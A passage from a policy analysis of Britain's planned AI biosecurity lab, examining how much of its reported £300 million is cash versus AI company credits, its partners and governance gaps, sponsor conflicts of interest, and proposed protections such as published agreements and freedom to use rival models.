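The Cabinet Office adds the first, third and fourth rows together to get "up to £300mn". The same total appears in the headline of Paul's *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*, on the radio station LBC's website. Up to two thirds of it is in kind. The exact share depends on how much Anthropic contributes, because only its figure is a maximum. If Anthropic gave £50 million, the total would be £250 million and the share in kind would be 60%.

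The government has not said how long the £100 million of public money has to last. It would come to £25 million a year over four years, or £10 million a year over ten. Either way, the lab is a small part of British spending on biosecurity. The government has announced more than £1.83 billion for a network of National Biosecurity Centres, over 18 times as much. The extra £120 million for UK AISI also exceeds the lab's cash funding.

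### What credits can and cannot buy

Model credits work like a prepaid card for one company's services. If the lab sent Claude a question, for example, Anthropic would deduct the price from the lab's balance. The lab could use credits to run AI agents that read thousands of papers, write software, compare genetic sequences or plan experiments. It cannot use them to pay salaries or rent, and it cannot spend Anthropic's credits on an OpenAI model.

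In the sewage example, the lab could use credits to have a model examine the sequences and write a report, but it would need cash for the people who collect the samples, the machines that read the DNA and the scientist who investigates an alarm. A vaccine project would need even more cash, because testing in animals and people costs far more than producing a list of promising designs. If the lab has plenty of credits and little cash, it may produce designs faster than anyone can test them.

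Computing could be more flexible than credits if OpenAI lets the lab run other developers' software on it. The announcement combines computing and credits in a single figure, so outsiders can't tell how much of the £100 million is computing or what the lab may do with it.

The companies' £200 million is also difficult to value. A company normally values credits at the price customers pay, but giving them away costs it only what it spends on running the models. If, for illustration, that were 40p for every pound charged, £100 million in credits would cost the company £40 million. The value of credits also depends on current prices. If a company halves its prices, the lab can do twice as much with the same balance, but if the lab switches to a new model at double the price, it can do only half as much.

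The credits' value to the lab depends on what it would otherwise have bought. If it would have spent £30 million of its own money on the two companies' models, the credits save it that amount. The other £170 million in credits lets it do extra work that it would not have considered worth the full price. Some of that work may be excellent, but the lab would probably have preferred £170 million in cash.

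The lab's use of classified information could further reduce the value of the credits. Access to this information is meant to be the lab's main advantage over a university, but the lab presumably can't send it to an ordinary commercial service. DSIT's deputy director has to arrange secure computing for it. Unless the companies allow their models to run on those secure systems, the lab could use the credits only for its less sensitive work.

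For some purposes, though, credits that come with model access are worth more than cash. OpenAI will provide its models through Rosalind Biodefense, the programme that gives vetted users access to GPT-Rosalind. A lab with a large budget but no such agreement might not be able to buy this access. It is scarce but not unique to Britain, since CEPI and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory already work with OpenAI in this way.

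Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that Nvidia also pledged computing power, worth $250 million, to British AI safety research earlier in October. Such gifts suit companies that have a lot of computing power and want to attract users. But if the government counts them as funding, it may overestimate how many scientists it has paid for.

### Partners and unsettled questions

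Google DeepMind's scientists and biosecurity experts will work with the lab on research, but the company has made a weaker promise about access to its models than OpenAI and Anthropic, saying that it "will look to" provide it. Basecamp Research, a London company that develops AI for the life sciences, has promised access to its specialised biological models. Its participation may be especially useful because developers of specialised models have been largely absent from government testing.

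The UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory will take part in the national initiative alongside the lab. They have the data and the duty to respond to an outbreak, so they will probably decide whether the lab's tools are used. The lab will also work with the medicines regulator, the MHRA, on preparing for health emergencies and regulating medicines designed by AI.

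A scientific advisory committee will include people from universities, industry and non-profit organisations. The Cabinet Office has promised details later. For now, membership of this committee is the only formal role for civil society. The government has not named a university or non-profit partner, or announced an independent review of the lab's work.

Stan points out that the announcement did not include a director, a site or a start date. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* adds that details of the lab's remit and operations had yet to emerge. As of early November, the government does not appear to have announced any of these details.

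Companies have promised to support the lab, although it has no published rules on how to accept that support. The lack of rules is less alarming given that DSIT planned to make the main decisions over about a year. By June 2026 it was advertising for a deputy director, who would advise ministers on the lab's legal form, board and relationship to government, recruit a chair and chief executive, and raise money from companies and philanthropists. On this timetable, many of the decisions would be made in mid-2027.

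It is also unclear how independent the lab will be. DSIT calls it "government-adjacent", and the deputy director reports to UK AISI's chief technology officer. Responsibility for UK AISI is moving to the prime minister's office and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. This move may explain why the Cabinet Office announced a project that DSIT had started.

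*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) presents the lab as part of a wider strategy of creating AI institutions outside existing departments. Such bodies can often hire faster and pay more than a ministry. The Cabinet Office wants the lab to have enough autonomy to move as quickly as an AI company, but that would not necessarily leave it free to criticise a sponsor. A non-profit outside government might also not have to answer freedom-of-information requests, so the lab's legal form will affect how much the public can learn about its dealings with companies.

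### The conflict of interest

AI companies acknowledge that their models could add to biological risk, as OpenAI did with its High rating for ChatGPT Agent. Executives increasingly believe that biology may be the next field after cybersecurity to need protection as models become more powerful, according to OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’*. These companies gain from a successful defence, but they gain more from faster vaccine design, which creates demand for their models, than from tighter limits on access, which reduce it.

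OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* sets out a five-part plan that begins with trusted access for defenders and faster medical countermeasures. The first closely matches the support OpenAI will give the lab, and the second closely matches one of the lab's first tasks. This is weak evidence that OpenAI influenced the lab, because DSIT had listed countermeasures and surveillance among the lab's likely programmes months before the companies' support became public, and almost any biosecurity organisation would want faster vaccines.

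A more practical concern is who chooses the lab's individual projects. In the ordinary application process, described in OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, a team submits a proposal and OpenAI decides whether to support it, without giving detailed reasons for rejections. If the lab had to apply this way for each project, one of its sponsors would be helping to set its research agenda. OpenAI could largely avoid this problem by giving the lab a single balance to spend as it chose.

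The lab's work with the MHRA creates a sharper conflict of interest. Anthropic and Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's sister company, both have an interest in drug design and would benefit from rules that made it easy to approve medicines designed by AI. The lab is supposed to inform the MHRA's rules on these medicines while relying on the companies' models and technical staff.

The lab could also become more dependent on its sponsors. If it builds its early-warning system around one company's model, it will have to pay the full price or rebuild the system when the credits run out. A sponsor could also withhold a new model, as Anthropic did with UK AISI in September, or withdraw one on the US government's orders, as Anthropic did in June. A British lab would have no say in such an order. Ben Spencer, the opposition's AI spokesman, raised a related worry, asking whether Britain might lose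 access to American technology if it aligned with EU rules. The News International's *World’s first AI-powered lab aims to prevent future pandemics* reports that he also dismissed the whole package as a "shopping list of projects".

Personal ties between the companies and the government make it harder for outsiders to judge these arrangements. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. His move doesn't show that anyone acted improperly, and the government needs advisers who understand the industry. But DSIT has also given one official the job of both raising money from AI companies and overseeing the arrangements for testing their models. That official is in a poor position to insist on difficult tests while asking the same company for a large gift.

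How much this conflict of interest matters depends on the lab's work. If the lab helps to design a vaccine, trials will show whether it works, whoever paid for the computing. A sponsor could much more easily influence a judgement on whether its own model is safe to release. The conflict is therefore tolerable for the lab's first two tasks but would become serious if the government later asked the lab to evaluate models.

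### The case for company support

The companies control the most capable models and employ engineers who know how to get good results from them, and public money cannot easily replace either. Attackers may use similar models, so it would make little sense to give defenders worse ones. The lab has support from two rival companies and research links to a third, so it depends less on any one company than a project with a single sponsor would.

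Many people would add that companies that create a risk should help pay for protection against it. This is a good argument for a contribution, but it supports a compulsory levy better than a gift. With a levy, Parliament would set the amount, and a company could not choose the recipient or stop paying after a disagreement. But a levy would take time to pass into law and would provide money without access to restricted models. Britain could reasonably use both, with the levy paying for staff and voluntary agreements providing access.

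### Protections that would answer the concern

The lab's most important protection is the cash the government has already provided. This should be enough to keep the lab open if every company left, provided the lab spends it on staff, laboratory work and any service that officials rely on during an outbreak. Credits could then support extra research that the lab could do without. Philanthropic donations would add to the cash, but they would do little for the lab's independence if the donors had large stakes in AI companies.

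The government could also publish its agreements with the companies. The agreements should state how each company valued its credits, when the credits expire, what conditions apply and how either side can withdraw. They should also state whether a company may read the lab's questions or train its models on them, since a long series of questions could reveal what British scientists fear most. Britain published its 2025 memorandum with Google DeepMind, and the memorandum's clause on public contracts would be useful in these agreements too.

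The lab must be free to use rival models, including open-weight ones, and to compare them. It could design its software so that staff can replace one model with another, and regularly try a replacement to check that this works. This would take some time and money at first, but it would strengthen the lab's position when negotiating new terms. Advisory committee members who work for a sponsor could also leave the room when the committee discusses that sponsor's products.

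Freedom to publish will be the hardest protection to put in writing. OpenAI asks teams in its programme to share their results as widely as possible. That suits a lab that has found a better way to detect a virus, but it is less clear what would happen if the lab found that a sponsor's model gave dangerous answers or performed badly in an emergency. The lab should be able to publish such findings after people with no stake in the company have checked them for information hazards. The sponsor could have a fixed period to repair a dangerous fault before publication, but it should not have a veto.
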